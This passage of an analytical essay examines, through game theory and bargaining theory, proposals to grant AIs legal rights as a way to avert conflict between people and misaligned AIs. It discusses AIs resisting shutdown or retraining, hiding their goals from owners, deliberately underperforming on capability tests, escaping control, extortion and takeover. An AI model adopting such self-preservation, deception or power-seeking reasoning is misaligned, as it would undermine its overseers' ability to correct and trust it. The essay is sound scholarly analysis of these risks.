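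Early experiments are somewhat encouraging. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained small models to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested them on written choices with astronomically high stakes. The best training methods raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B chose a safe "Cooperate" option from about 2 percent to about 70 percent, but an AI that still gambled in three cases out of ten would not be safe to rely on. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also reports that risk aversion carried over to unfamiliar settings, in models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, but leaves open whether such preferences are coherent enough for people to buy the models' cooperation.

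Without such training, newer models seem to be getting less cautious. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens in a game and an even chance of 20 or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models they tested, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

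These results provide little evidence about whether the models could have enough. As Mikaelson and colleagues point out, someone may choose a small guaranteed amount because they dislike risk or because they have no use for a larger one, and the tests can't distinguish these reasons. Many of the newer models also seemed to treat every choice as an arithmetic problem, whatever the stakes. A model that does this in a game may not do it when offered real money or a way out of its developer's control.

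### Short time horizons

An AI that cares only about the near future, such as one with ten minutes to finish a coding task, has less use for power. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons, risk aversion and goals that take few resources to fulfil among the things that make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive. Suppose an AI has a task that would take 6 hours on one server. A second server would double its speed, but it would need 4 hours to get one and couldn't work on the task in the meantime. With the second server, it would finish after 7 hours, so it should use only the first. For a 10-hour task, the second server would save it an hour.

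This limit also weakens as an AI becomes more capable. If it could get the second server in ten minutes, doing so would save time on any task that would otherwise take more than twenty. Mallen also warns that an AI's preferences about the short term may turn into longer-term ones while it is in use.

### When enough is still too much

Even a fully satiable AI may need a great deal. If the modest agent had needed 25 units in its world of 20, it would have taken all 20, as the logarithmic agent did. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might be satisfied with a few solar systems and still ruin the Earth, because it would start gathering resources here. It would not need to kill everyone, but if it didn't care about people, it might not try to avoid doing so.

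They add, as Levinstein and Rushing did, that an AI may see people as a threat because they could build a rival to it. Such an AI could have everything it wanted today and still have a reason to disarm people before they acted. The strength of that reason would depend on what the AI expected people to do, and people would also be trying to guess what the AI would do.

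## Mutual fear between humans and AIs: a game-theoretic case for rights

If people and an AI each plan around a guess about the other, each side's risk of being attacked depends partly on what the other expects, so neither can treat that risk as fixed. Game theory studies such situations mathematically. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use it to argue that an AI's legal position can drive it into conflict with people. Barnett drew on their paper in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, where he proposed bringing AIs into the legal system.

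Salib and Goldstein consider misaligned AIs that are moderately powerful and can anticipate what people will do. Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control but would risk losing a fight. Under present law, it is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40 percent of the developer's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, and courts and police will support that decision. The developer benefits from the replacement, but everyone bears the risk that the AI will fight back.

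### The game without rights

Salib and Goldstein reduce the situation to two players, humans and AIs, each of which can attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means permanently taking power away from people, since a partial attack would leave them able to strike back. The table lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

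| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that it serves each side best whatever the other does. If humans attack, the AI gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring them. The same reasoning applies to humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides would be better off if both held back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

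The payoffs assume that the winner of a war gets resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than being attacked. The two sides' combined payoff is 6000 if they stay at peace, 5000 if only one attacks, and 2000 if both do. Threats of punishment don't deter the AI, because it already expects people to delete or retrain it if they can.

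The AI in this game has a stronger motive to attack when humans leave it alone than when they attack it. Attacking instead of ignoring humans gains it 2000 points in the first case and 1000 in the second, because it can take resources from people who aren't fighting back. In Hobbes's terms, competition would be enough to start this war without any distrust. The game therefore doesn't support the constraint-only view, although it appears to.

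Fear would decide whether the AI attacks if attacking alone were worth less than peace. Suppose a lone attacker gets 2500 instead of 5000. The AI should then ignore humans if it is sure they will ignore it, and attack only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above one in three. Similarly, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) argues that a stable peace is impossible if the AI would gain or break even by confronting people, because people who foresee this will act first. The AI's incentive to confront people also rises if it expects an attack soon, so fear on one side can create a reason for fear on the other.

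Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to resolve. The choice is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it gives weaker support to their claim that war is the default, because that result comes from the payoffs they chose.

### Why a right not to be shut down fails

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained without their consent, but owners could still make their AIs work all day on the owners' projects. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game in which humans can exploit the AI or ignore it, and the AI can attack or obey.

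| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1500, 3500 | 3000, 3000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does. The AI knows this and obeys, because obeying gives it 1500 rather than 1000. The result is peaceful, but it depends on people treating the AI badly. If they became kinder and left it to its own projects, the AI would attack to get 5000.

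The peace is also fragile. In the first game, an AI that didn't resist got nothing and humans got 5000. The right in effect moves 1500 of those points to the AI. The transfer must be more than 1000 to keep the AI obedient. It must also be less than 2000, so that humans keep more than 3000 and don't prefer to ignore the AI. If a one-sided attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, the transfer would have to be both more than 1000 and less than 999, so no transfer would work.

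This calculation assumes that humans lose a point for every point the AI gains, which need not be true. Storing a model's weights may cost a company very little and matter a lot to the AI. If the right took 100 points from humans and gave the AI 1,100, humans would keep 3,899 in the second version and the AI would still prefer to obey. Salib and Goldstein's argument works against bare rights that take a lot from humans, but they are too quick to dismiss bare rights in general.

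Their other objection is that the AI may not believe the promise. People could placate the AI by granting the right, then withdraw the right once they had found a safe way to attack. The more they give up by honoring the right, the more reason they have to withdraw it. This is a commitment problem, in which someone cannot make a promise believable because they will later have reason to break it.

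Growing AI power creates the same problem in the other direction. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20. Humans have an 80 percent chance of winning today, so they can expect 64 units from war and the AI can expect 16. Next year the odds will be reversed. The AI will then expect 64 units from war and accept no less in peace. That would leave humans with at most 36 units, so they do better to fight now and expect 64.

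A deal that gave humans 70 units and the AI 30 would be better for both than war today. But next year the AI could get more by fighting, so humans have no reason to trust it to keep the deal. This explanation of preventive war comes from the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining theory. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as possible examples. They call the situation a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. A right not to be shut down makes the trap worse if it gives the AI time to become more powerful.

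### What contracts add

The AI and its developer can't solve this by signing a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave either no court to enforce the contract or nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary commercial contracts instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked.

Without a court, even a small sale is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1, and a buyer who values them at 6 offers to pay 3. If both perform, each ends up with 3. But each would rather take what the other hands over and give nothing in return. A court changes this by making the cheat pay damages.

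| | Payoffs without a court | Payoffs with a court |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3 each | 3 each |
| One performs and the other cheats | 0 for the performer, 5 for the cheat | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

With a court, performing is the dominant strategy, since it gives 3 instead of 2 if the other side performs and 2 instead of 1 if the other side doesn't.

By itself, the right to make contracts would be worth little to an AI. It would also need property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib pointed out that any digital coins in a future GPT-6's wallet would by default belong to its developer. The AI would also need tort rights, which let it sue people who damage it or its property. Otherwise a customer could threaten to destroy the AI unless it worked for free. Salib and Goldstein note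 that corporations already have all these rights.

Each trade earns both sides 3 points, while attacking a peaceful partner earns the attacker 5,000. But the parties can trade repeatedly, and a successful attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001 points, so if both expect to trade more times than that, each does better by trading than by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that self-interest would then make peace believable without a separate promise.

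They cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite, so the pattern is real but has many exceptions. The First World War, for instance, broke out between countries that traded heavily with each other. We also can't infer much from this evidence about trade with a partner that may soon be much stronger than we are.

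### How patient the traders must be

Salib and Goldstein leave out the discounting of later gains. They say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. Let *d* be the value of a gain one trade from now, as a fraction of the same gain today. Endless trade is then worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

This is more than 5000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, endless trade is worth 6000, and it takes 3,583 trades instead of 1,667 to pass 5000. At 0.999, it is worth only 3000, so no number of trades would be enough.

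This condition is easier to meet the more often they trade. With one trade a day, a *d* of 0.9994 means valuing next year's gains at about 80 percent of this year's. With one trade a week, the figure is about 97 percent. With thousands of trades a day, the condition would be easy to meet, as long as each trade was still worth 3 points. The result depends on how many years of profit from trade a successful attack would be worth, which nobody knows.

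Even a perfectly patient AI has to discount future trades, because the trading might stop, for example if people withdraw its rights. If it trades once a day and thinks the chance of the trading stopping is more than about 20 percent a year, its *d* falls below 0.9994.

A known end date is worse. Suppose both sides know they will have nothing left to trade after the 10,000th exchange. In the last round, each can get 3 points by trading or 5000 by attacking a peaceful partner, so both attack. Each side can foresee this, so it gains almost nothing by holding back in the round before, and both attack then instead. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so both attack at the start.

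Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires trade with no fixed end, but their appendix seems to show cooperation in a game of only three rounds. In that game, each side earns 4 points per round if both cooperate, for a total of 12, while a side that attacks alone finishes with 10. Cooperation holds there only because the attacker finishes with 10 however much it has already earned. If it kept the 8 points from the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. Each side would then expect the other to attack in the last round, and so would have reason to attack earlier.

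The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5000 while trade makes both sides richer. After 1,667 trades, humans have gained 5,001 points that an attacker might seize. An AI would have no use for some of those gains, such as vaccines, but it could use new data centers. If an attacker could capture half of the gains, the prize would rise to about 7,500 and *d* would have to be above 0.9996. Trade therefore increases the incentive to attack as well as the incentive to stay at peace.

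Filan (2025), in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, asked Salib about several of these worries, including that an AI might use the proceeds of trade to get better at war. Salib said people should be "medium worried" about this. He agreed that a predictable war in the near future would lead both sides to fight now, and that rising AI power could strengthen the motive to strike early. He thought an end two million years away might not matter, because neither side could plan around it. But both sides have to believe that trade might continue indefinitely, so peace would depend partly on nobody finding convincing evidence that it will end.

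### Why rights don't end the fear

Even if trade is worth more than 5000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because an AI that is certain humans will attack gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by trying to trade. Contracts have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will, but needs some assurance of that.

How much assurance the AI needs depends on the value of trade, *V*. If humans attack with probability *q*, trading gives the AI (1 − *q*)*V* on average, while attacking gives it 1000*q* + 5000(1 − *q*).

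| Value of continued trade | Smallest *d* that gives this value | Chance of human attack below which the AI should trade |
|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | about 0.9994 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.9995 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 83% |
| 50,000 | 0.99994 | 98% |

When trade is worth just over 5,000, the AI should attack if it sees even a one in 500 chance that humans will. At 10,000, it can tolerate a much higher chance of attack. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than war, so they expect both sides to choose it. Peace is an equilibrium whether trade is worth 50,000 or barely passes the 1,667-trade threshold, but their argument is much stronger at 50,000.

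*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also discusses human-AI relations as a stag hunt, and lists three gaps in current AI development. Developers can't see clearly what their systems want, the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their interests, and the systems have no remedy when people break agreements with them. A right to sue would give them such a remedy, at least for small disputes.

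Salib and Goldstein argue that people could give further assurance by granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. At that point people could still force AIs to work for nothing, so giving up that advantage would be a signal that is hard to fake. They suggest granting the rights as soon as AIs can use them for their own benefit, and compare less capable systems to children, whom most American states allow to cancel their contracts.

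To reassure readers who worry about granting rights too soon, they add that people would probably override those rights if an AI did something frightening. This weakens the signal because, as with Hobbes's ruler, an AI would expect people to take the rights back in an emergency, perhaps one caused by a different AI. Rights that are easier to withdraw are safer for people to grant, but they reassure the AI less.

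### How long people would have something to sell

Trade can keep the peace only while humans have something AIs want. AIs might buy land or computers from people, but those sales would stop once the AIs owned what they needed. In the long run, the argument depends on AIs still wanting human labour.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still find work even if AIs were better at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up least. In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice would lose $500 in fees by doing the return herself, so she hires Betty even though Betty is slower.

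Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible but is short of computer chips. An hour of chip time spent on primes is worth 100 points to it, and looking after its own servers would take one such hour. If a person will do the job for goods worth 20 points to the AI, hiring the person leaves it 80 points better off. If the AI then gets ten times better at finding primes, the hour is worth 1,000 points, and hiring the person for the same goods leaves it 980 points better off. Greater ability can therefore make human help more valuable, and the AI will never run out of primes to look for.

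The argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need. Suppose energy is scarce instead, and a robot needs 5 units to maintain the servers while a human worker needs 50 to stay alive. Hiring the worker would waste 45 units that could go to finding primes. Salib and Goldstein admit that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage by developing fusion power, but this would help only if the next shortage were of chips and not of something else people need.

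Even where people keep a comparative advantage, their wages could be too low to live on. Filan raised this with Salib, and also suggested that explaining a job to a human might take a very advanced AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen. He said competition could push wages almost to zero if far more people wanted the work than AIs needed.

Trade can also be better for an AI than no trade and still be worse than conquest. An AI might save 80 points by hiring a server technician but gain far more by taking over the land and power that keep the technician alive. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines this with a model in which humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose people need 20 percent of it to be as well off as they were before AI, and this share is enough to sustain their work. If an AI that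 doesn't care about them shares, it keeps the other 80 percent and gets their help. Sharing is better for it if it would be only 70 percent as productive per unit of resources without that help. If it would be 85 percent as productive, it does better by taking everything.

Of the AI's abilities, only its ability to manage without people affects this condition. Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will be more independent, because they will be able to do human jobs and run their own supply chains. This seems likely, though new kinds of human work could slow it down. Once the AI is fully independent, people can keep their 20 percent only if they could destroy more than 20 percent of its potential output in a conflict, or if it cares about them. Otherwise, a peaceful agreement may leave them poorer than before AI, because it only has to be better for them than a fight.

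### When the AI is too strong

Salib and Goldstein accept that their remedy would not work on an arbitrarily powerful AI. If it could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had no use for human labour, it would have no reason to trade. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true, since people could destroy what it wanted to seize even if they lost. In the interview, Salib compared this to the United States and Guatemala. America could take Guatemala's resources by force but buys its coffee instead, because war brings some losses and trade works. The comparison leaves out other restraints on America, including its own voters, which a misaligned AI might not have.

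Rights could increase the danger by helping a moderately powerful AI become one of these very strong AIs, which might then turn on people as Bostrom warned. Salib and Goldstein still think rights would reduce the danger overall, because in their model war is practically certain without them.

That conclusion depends on how likely war is in the first game. Suppose humans would lose an early war half the time, and that granting rights leads to a 40 percent chance of eventual disaster. If war is certain without rights, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, so granting rights is better. But if war is only 60 percent likely, the chance of disaster falls to 30 percent, so withholding rights is better.

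*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing resources they need to exist. One of its answers to the worry that a superintelligence might later abandon the agreement is that AIs would want it as protection against each other. This might give them a lasting reason to support property law among themselves, but it doesn't explain why they would keep including people who had become too weak to matter.

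### The kind of freedom the model supports

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to be able to earn money, own property and sue, but would withhold several rights that people have. AIs would have no right to improve themselves, since a sudden jump in ability could make people doubt that peace would last. They would have no right to copy themselves without supervision, because their numbers could soon exceed ours and the copies might work together. They would also not have comprehensive privacy, because it could hide new abilities and make it harder for each side to judge who would win a war. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on voting and other political rights.

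The proposal would also attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to record how they use computing power, give regulators copies of their weights, and stay out of weapons and politics. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much the breach helped the AI become uncontrollable, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Fines and trading bans could deter an AI with money and contracts, since it would have something to lose.

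People would keep some means of hurting the AI too. Salib and Goldstein suggest an imperfect off switch, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Neither would have to work every time to deter an attack.

The model therefore supports letting moderately powerful AIs do business under close supervision, but not releasing them from human control. It also gives no reason to think that the motive for power would disappear if there were no people. The AI holds back because it would lose profitable trade and might not win. Supervision also puts the AI at risk, because people who hold copies of its weights and can see what it is doing are better placed to attack it. If trade is worth 10,000 points to the AI, it can tolerate up to an 83 percent risk of attack, but if trade is worth barely more than attacking, fear of the safeguards could lead it to attack.

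## Whether an AI with legal freedom would still have reason to break the rules

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein ask which rights would keep moderately powerful AIs at peace with people. Barnett makes a broader claim about motive, that a misaligned AI with enough legal rights would usually do better by obeying the law than by breaking it.

### Barnett's argument

*Consider granting AIs freedom*, which Barnett posted in December 2024, begins by forecasting that within about ten years AI agents will be able to make long-term plans and carry them out alone, and that some will have goals people don't share. He expects these agents to arrive before any AI is far more capable than people, so the first misaligned ones will be too weak to take over the world, and their owners will be able to modify them or shut them down at any time. Such an agent can try to escape to computers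 outside its owner's control or try to persuade people to give it more freedom.

An AI agent has a reason to pretend that it has the right goals as long as its owner can delete or retrain it for having the wrong ones. The owner then has a reason to watch the agent more closely, which gives the agent a reason to get better at pretending. Barnett calls this a "perpetual arms race of mistrust". If the law protected the agent and let it own property and make contracts, it could admit what it wanted and pursue it openly through trade.

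Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it turned to theft or fraud, it would risk imprisonment or deactivation, and it would make no paperclips in the meantime. If it could earn money, it could buy or manufacture paperclips instead. Barnett admits that the argument fails for some AIs. An AI that valued stealing for its own sake would steal regardless of its rights, though he thinks such goals are rare.

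He wants people to grant AIs a carefully chosen set of rights, rather than every right they ask for, and to keep some controls. He also thinks the policy would do little harm if alignment turned out to be easy, because an aligned AI could give its income to the people it cared about.

The forecast is plausible, but the period it describes will end, and AIs would probably keep their rights afterward. Barnett is right that fear of deletion gives an AI a reason to hide its goals, but an AI planning something that was still illegal would hide that too. The paperclip example is convincing for an AI of human ability, which would run a serious risk of getting caught, but a more capable AI might not run that risk.

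### Moving the line

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Barnett had mistaken a symptom for the problem. He compared the proposal to handing burglars our money so that they no longer need to sneak in. In his view, a capable agent will look for deceptive ways to get anything that others don't want it to have. If AIs can't own property, an AI that wants property will look for a way to hold it secretly. Even if they can, an AI that would gain from something still forbidden, such as evading taxes or releasing a pandemic, will look for a way to do it.

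Byrnes gave the example of a paperclip maximiser, which can make some paperclips without property and more with it. It might make even more if it could also start a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick. He suspected that Barnett saw a ban on property as intolerable and a ban on germ weapons as reasonable because humans see them that way.

Suppose the AI makes 10 paperclips if it has no property, 100 if it has property and obeys the law, and 130 if it has property and commits crimes without getting caught. If the authorities catch it, it makes none.

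| What the law forbids | Paperclips if the AI obeys | Paperclips if it gets away with breaking the law | Chance of success that justifies breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning property | 10 | 100 | above 10% |
| Only other crimes | 100 | 130 | above 77% |

Byrnes is right that a motive remains after the reform, because the AI could still gain 30 paperclips. But where people draw the line matters, because the AI loses much less by obeying the second law and so needs much better odds before breaking it. How much better depends on how many paperclips it could gain through crime. If it could gain 1,000, the threshold would fall back to 10 percent, and the right to own property would have achieved nothing.

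Byrnes also argued that if developers could make AIs with no wish to steal or start pandemics, they could also make AIs with no wish to own property. This argument is less convincing. Suppose training makes the AI dislike breaking the law as much as losing 40 paperclips. If it can legally own property, even a crime that is certain to succeed is now worth only 90, so it obeys. If it can't, owning property secretly is worth 60 and obeying is worth only 10, so it breaks the law. Imperfect training can therefore prevent more lawbreaking when the law restricts the AI less.

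In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI has a contract with people who manage their side of it badly. The AI could double its wealth if they fell ill and died, and it thinks it has a 40 percent chance of getting caught if it starts a pandemic, which could kill millions. If the AI values every dollar equally and would lose everything if caught, it goes ahead, because the crime multiplies its wealth by 1.2 on average. An AI with logarithmic utility that would keep a tenth of its wealth if caught should hold back at those odds, but it should still start the pandemic if the risk of getting caught were below about 23 percent.

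Barnett answered that a pandemic would be a bad idea for AIs in the near future, because it would cause a recession and the survivors would retaliate. The threat of retaliation would deter an AI that expected to be caught, but Byrnes had in mind one that expected to keep its role secret.

### What Fearon's theory adds

Barnett replied more generally that different preferences don't make conflict inevitable, since people want different things and mostly live in peace. He cited *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which Fearon asks why states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over.

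In Fearon's example, two sides have $100 to divide. Either can start a fight that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such a deal always exists if fighting is costly for both sides, neither enjoys gambling, and they can divide what they are fighting over. Different aims are therefore not enough to explain a war, because something must also prevent the two sides from reaching a deal.

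The same reasoning applies to conflict between people and a misaligned AI. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side would have a 50 percent chance of winning. Each side would expect 40 percent from war, so it would accept any larger share in peace. If the AI had a 95 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 percent, the AI would expect about 94 percent from war and would accept nothing less in peace.

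| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Smallest share the AI accepts | Share people could keep in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 80% | 10% | 72% | 18% to 28% |
| 95% | 1% | about 94% | about 5% to 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | about 99.8% | about 0.1% to 0.2% |

Peace is possible in every row, so Barnett is right that an AI's different values don't make war inevitable. But the deals get worse for people as the AI gets stronger, and the range of acceptable deals narrows as war becomes less destructive. In the bottom row, an AI could end up with almost everything without going to war. Legal freedom might then affect the AI's methods of gaining power much more than the amount of power it gained.

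Byrnes objected that some of these deals are extortion. An AI that would profit from a pandemic could offer not to start one if people doubled its wealth. Both sides would prefer this to the pandemic, so it counts as a successful bargain in Fearon's sense. But if people paid, the same AI or another one could make a larger demand five minutes later. Byrnes imagined AIs eventually agreeing among themselves to take everything and offering people a painless death if they didn't resist, which could still be better for both sides than a war.

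He also pointed out that an AI might gain from secretly starting a pandemic even if it couldn't publicly threaten to start one. This is his best point against Barnett's use of the theory, because the theory concerns parties who know they are in a dispute and can negotiate. A bank can't negotiate with an embezzler it doesn't know about. The theory gives some reason to expect that people and AIs could avoid open war, but none to expect that AIs would avoid hidden crimes.

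Barnett replied that extortion would probably still leave people better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He thought people could at least have a comfortable retirement, though he admitted he hadn't fully defended this claim. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 5 percent of it would be five times everything people own today, but 0.1 percent would be only a tenth of that amount. People would also need their share to include things like farmland and clean air, which AIs might not produce more of.

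### Why a deal might fail

Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states fail to reach a deal. One is that each side has private knowledge of its own strength and a reason to mislead the other about it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds. In the $100 example, a side that was sure of winning would insist on at least $80, and a side with even odds would insist on at least $30. Those demands add up to $110, so no split would satisfy both. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work.

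Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that failures like this are especially likely between people and AIs with broadly human abilities. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do and to interpret its internal workings, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. Legal freedom could help if it made an AI willing to be tested honestly. But an AI that was stronger than people realised might expect them to restrict it once they found out, which would give it a reason to do badly on the tests on purpose.

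The other reason is the commitment problem that leads to preventive war. Fearon adds that the weakening side can have reason to fight even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. People might therefore have a reason to move against a free AI that had never broken a law, because it was getting richer every year.

A concession can also make the next demand harder to refuse. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and a war followed. An AI could similarly use money and computing power to strengthen its position. Powell (2006), building on Fearon's work, traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. This suggests that people who grant AIs property rights should do so gradually.

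Goldstein also expects that a war between people and AIs would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes agree to spare each other's cities and civilians. An AI may have neither, so the two sides would have no obvious agreement of this kind to make.

### Gaining power within the law

Barnett gave another version of his argument in a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. An AI could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and use the profits to buy an enormous number of paperclips. A violent takeover would be wasteful and risky by comparison. The AI's plans might leak, and other AIs whose goals it threatened would fight back. Barnett expects that any future world war would set one mixed group of people and AIs against another, because AIs would have no strong reason to unite against people.

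He also argued that as takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise can shrink. The bargaining table supports this, since an AI that can get 94 percent by agreement has very little to gain from fighting. But people may not want an AI to have 94 percent, even by agreement.

It might not need to bargain for that share. Suppose AIs own 1 percent of the world's wealth and reinvest their profits, so that their wealth grows by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. They would own half of all wealth after about 30 years and 94 percent after about 48, without breaking any laws. Taxes could slow this down, and people who held shares in AI businesses would benefit from the growth. But Barnett's incentives would not stop AIs from accumulating wealth this way, because they reward it.

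Barnett conceded that his comment didn't address a lawful and peaceful takeover in which people voluntarily hand over control. Another commenter thought such a takeover could be deadly. In his example, AIs bribe politicians to legalise the heat pollution from robot factories, which then spread across the ocean floor and boil the oceans. Barnett considered this violent and unlawful because of the bribes, so the commenter suggested replacing them with legal lobbying. The scenario is extreme, but it shows that the law is a weak limit on an AI that can influence legislation.

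One reader of *Consider granting AIs freedom* found corporations reassuring because the law makes most of them useful even though they ruthlessly pursue their own interests. Byrnes was not reassured, because corporations capture their regulators and have sold products such as leaded petrol at the public's expense. He added that, unlike AIs, corporations can't copy themselves and are run by people who need breathable air. His comparison suggests that law could keep AIs useful as long as people could enforce it and AIs didn't write it.

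Barnett thinks people should distinguish losing influence from suffering harm. Immigration, for example, reduces existing citizens' political and economic share of a country, but it can still make them richer. A commenter who works on AI control said he worried mainly about acts that would be crimes if a human did them, such as hacking, bribery and interfering in elections. Barnett objected that an AI without rights can hardly gain any independence legally, much as a prisoner breaks the law by escaping even if he only wants to live quietly. That is a fair criticism of a test that counts every escape as hostile, but the commenter's test was somewhat narrower. He would not have objected to an openly released AI that ran a software business and refused to hand over its earnings.

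The two also disagreed about paying AIs. The commenter wanted companies to pay AIs and also guard against theft, as banks do with their tellers. Barnett thought an AI would have little reason to trust a promise of payment that no law protected. He asked readers to imagine that aliens had created them in a laboratory and promised to pay them for admitting to disloyalty, but might freeze them first. The commenter agreed that legal enforcement would help, but thought it would only reduce a risk present in every deal, since a government can also take legal rights away. The commenter seems right that this is a matter of degree.

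### Would AIs protect human property?

Barnett expects people to have little economic importance in the long run. AIs could then harm people more easily but would have less reason to, because people would rarely get in their way, much as hunter-gatherers rarely get in anyone's way today. This argument covers only deliberate attacks, and Barnett recognises that people also destroy the habitats of wild animals that pose no threat to them. He thinks people would fare better than animals because they can negotiate and may be able to enhance their own abilities. He adds that AIs may want rules that protect weaker agents, since newer models will one day make them obsolete too.

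Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would have a stake in protecting everyone's, because if taking property by force became normal, every owner would have to fear being next. He also thinks property rights would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, because a company would have to persuade its AIs to hand over some of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them.

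Suppose AIs own 95 percent of everything and people own 5 percent. If the AIs seize people's share and divide it in proportion to what each AI already has, each AI's wealth grows by about 5 percent. The seizure is a mistake for an AI if the precedent creates more than a 5 percent chance that others will later take all its property. If people owned only 0.1 percent, a risk of just over 0.1 percent would be enough to make it a mistake. The argument against seizure gets stronger as people's share shrinks, provided that robbing people does put AIs at risk.

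AIs with legal freedom might still have reason to break the rules, because they could agree to respect each other's property but not humans'. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Filan and Assadi discuss British settlers in Tasmania, who upheld property law among themselves while they drove the island's Aboriginal people off their land. The interview also covers sudden improvements in coordination. If AIs became much better at making agreements with each other, they might no longer need a legal system that included people.

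### How far the comparison with people goes

Barnett thinks the usual argument for AI takeover "proves too much". If powerful agents with different values always had a reason to seize the world by force, he argues, history would contain far more attempts. He notes that his own values differ at least somewhat from almost everyone else's, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him.

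This is a good objection to anyone who predicts takeover from different values alone. It is weaker against the convergence view, because on that view too, the risks of seeking power usually outweigh the benefits. We also can't learn much from history about agents that could easily take over the world, because there have never been any. But people with a large advantage over a particular group, such as the settlers in Tasmania, have often used it.

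In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett also compares AIs to genetically engineered people. He expects that even if such people became much smarter than everyone else, most would work within existing institutions instead of trying to overthrow the government. But engineered people would presumably keep most ordinary human motives, which Byrnes doubts AIs would share.

Byrnes thinks nearly all people care deeply, by nature, about looking good to those they respect. Most of us never seriously consider theft or murder, so we have little idea how often we could get away with it. He described an acquaintance he considered a sociopath, who took most of the credit for a shared project and rose to run research at a major university. Human institutions can cope with a small minority of such people because nearly everyone else, including police and judges, wants to uphold the rules. If almost every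 AI lacked that motive, law enforcers would themselves need constant guarding.

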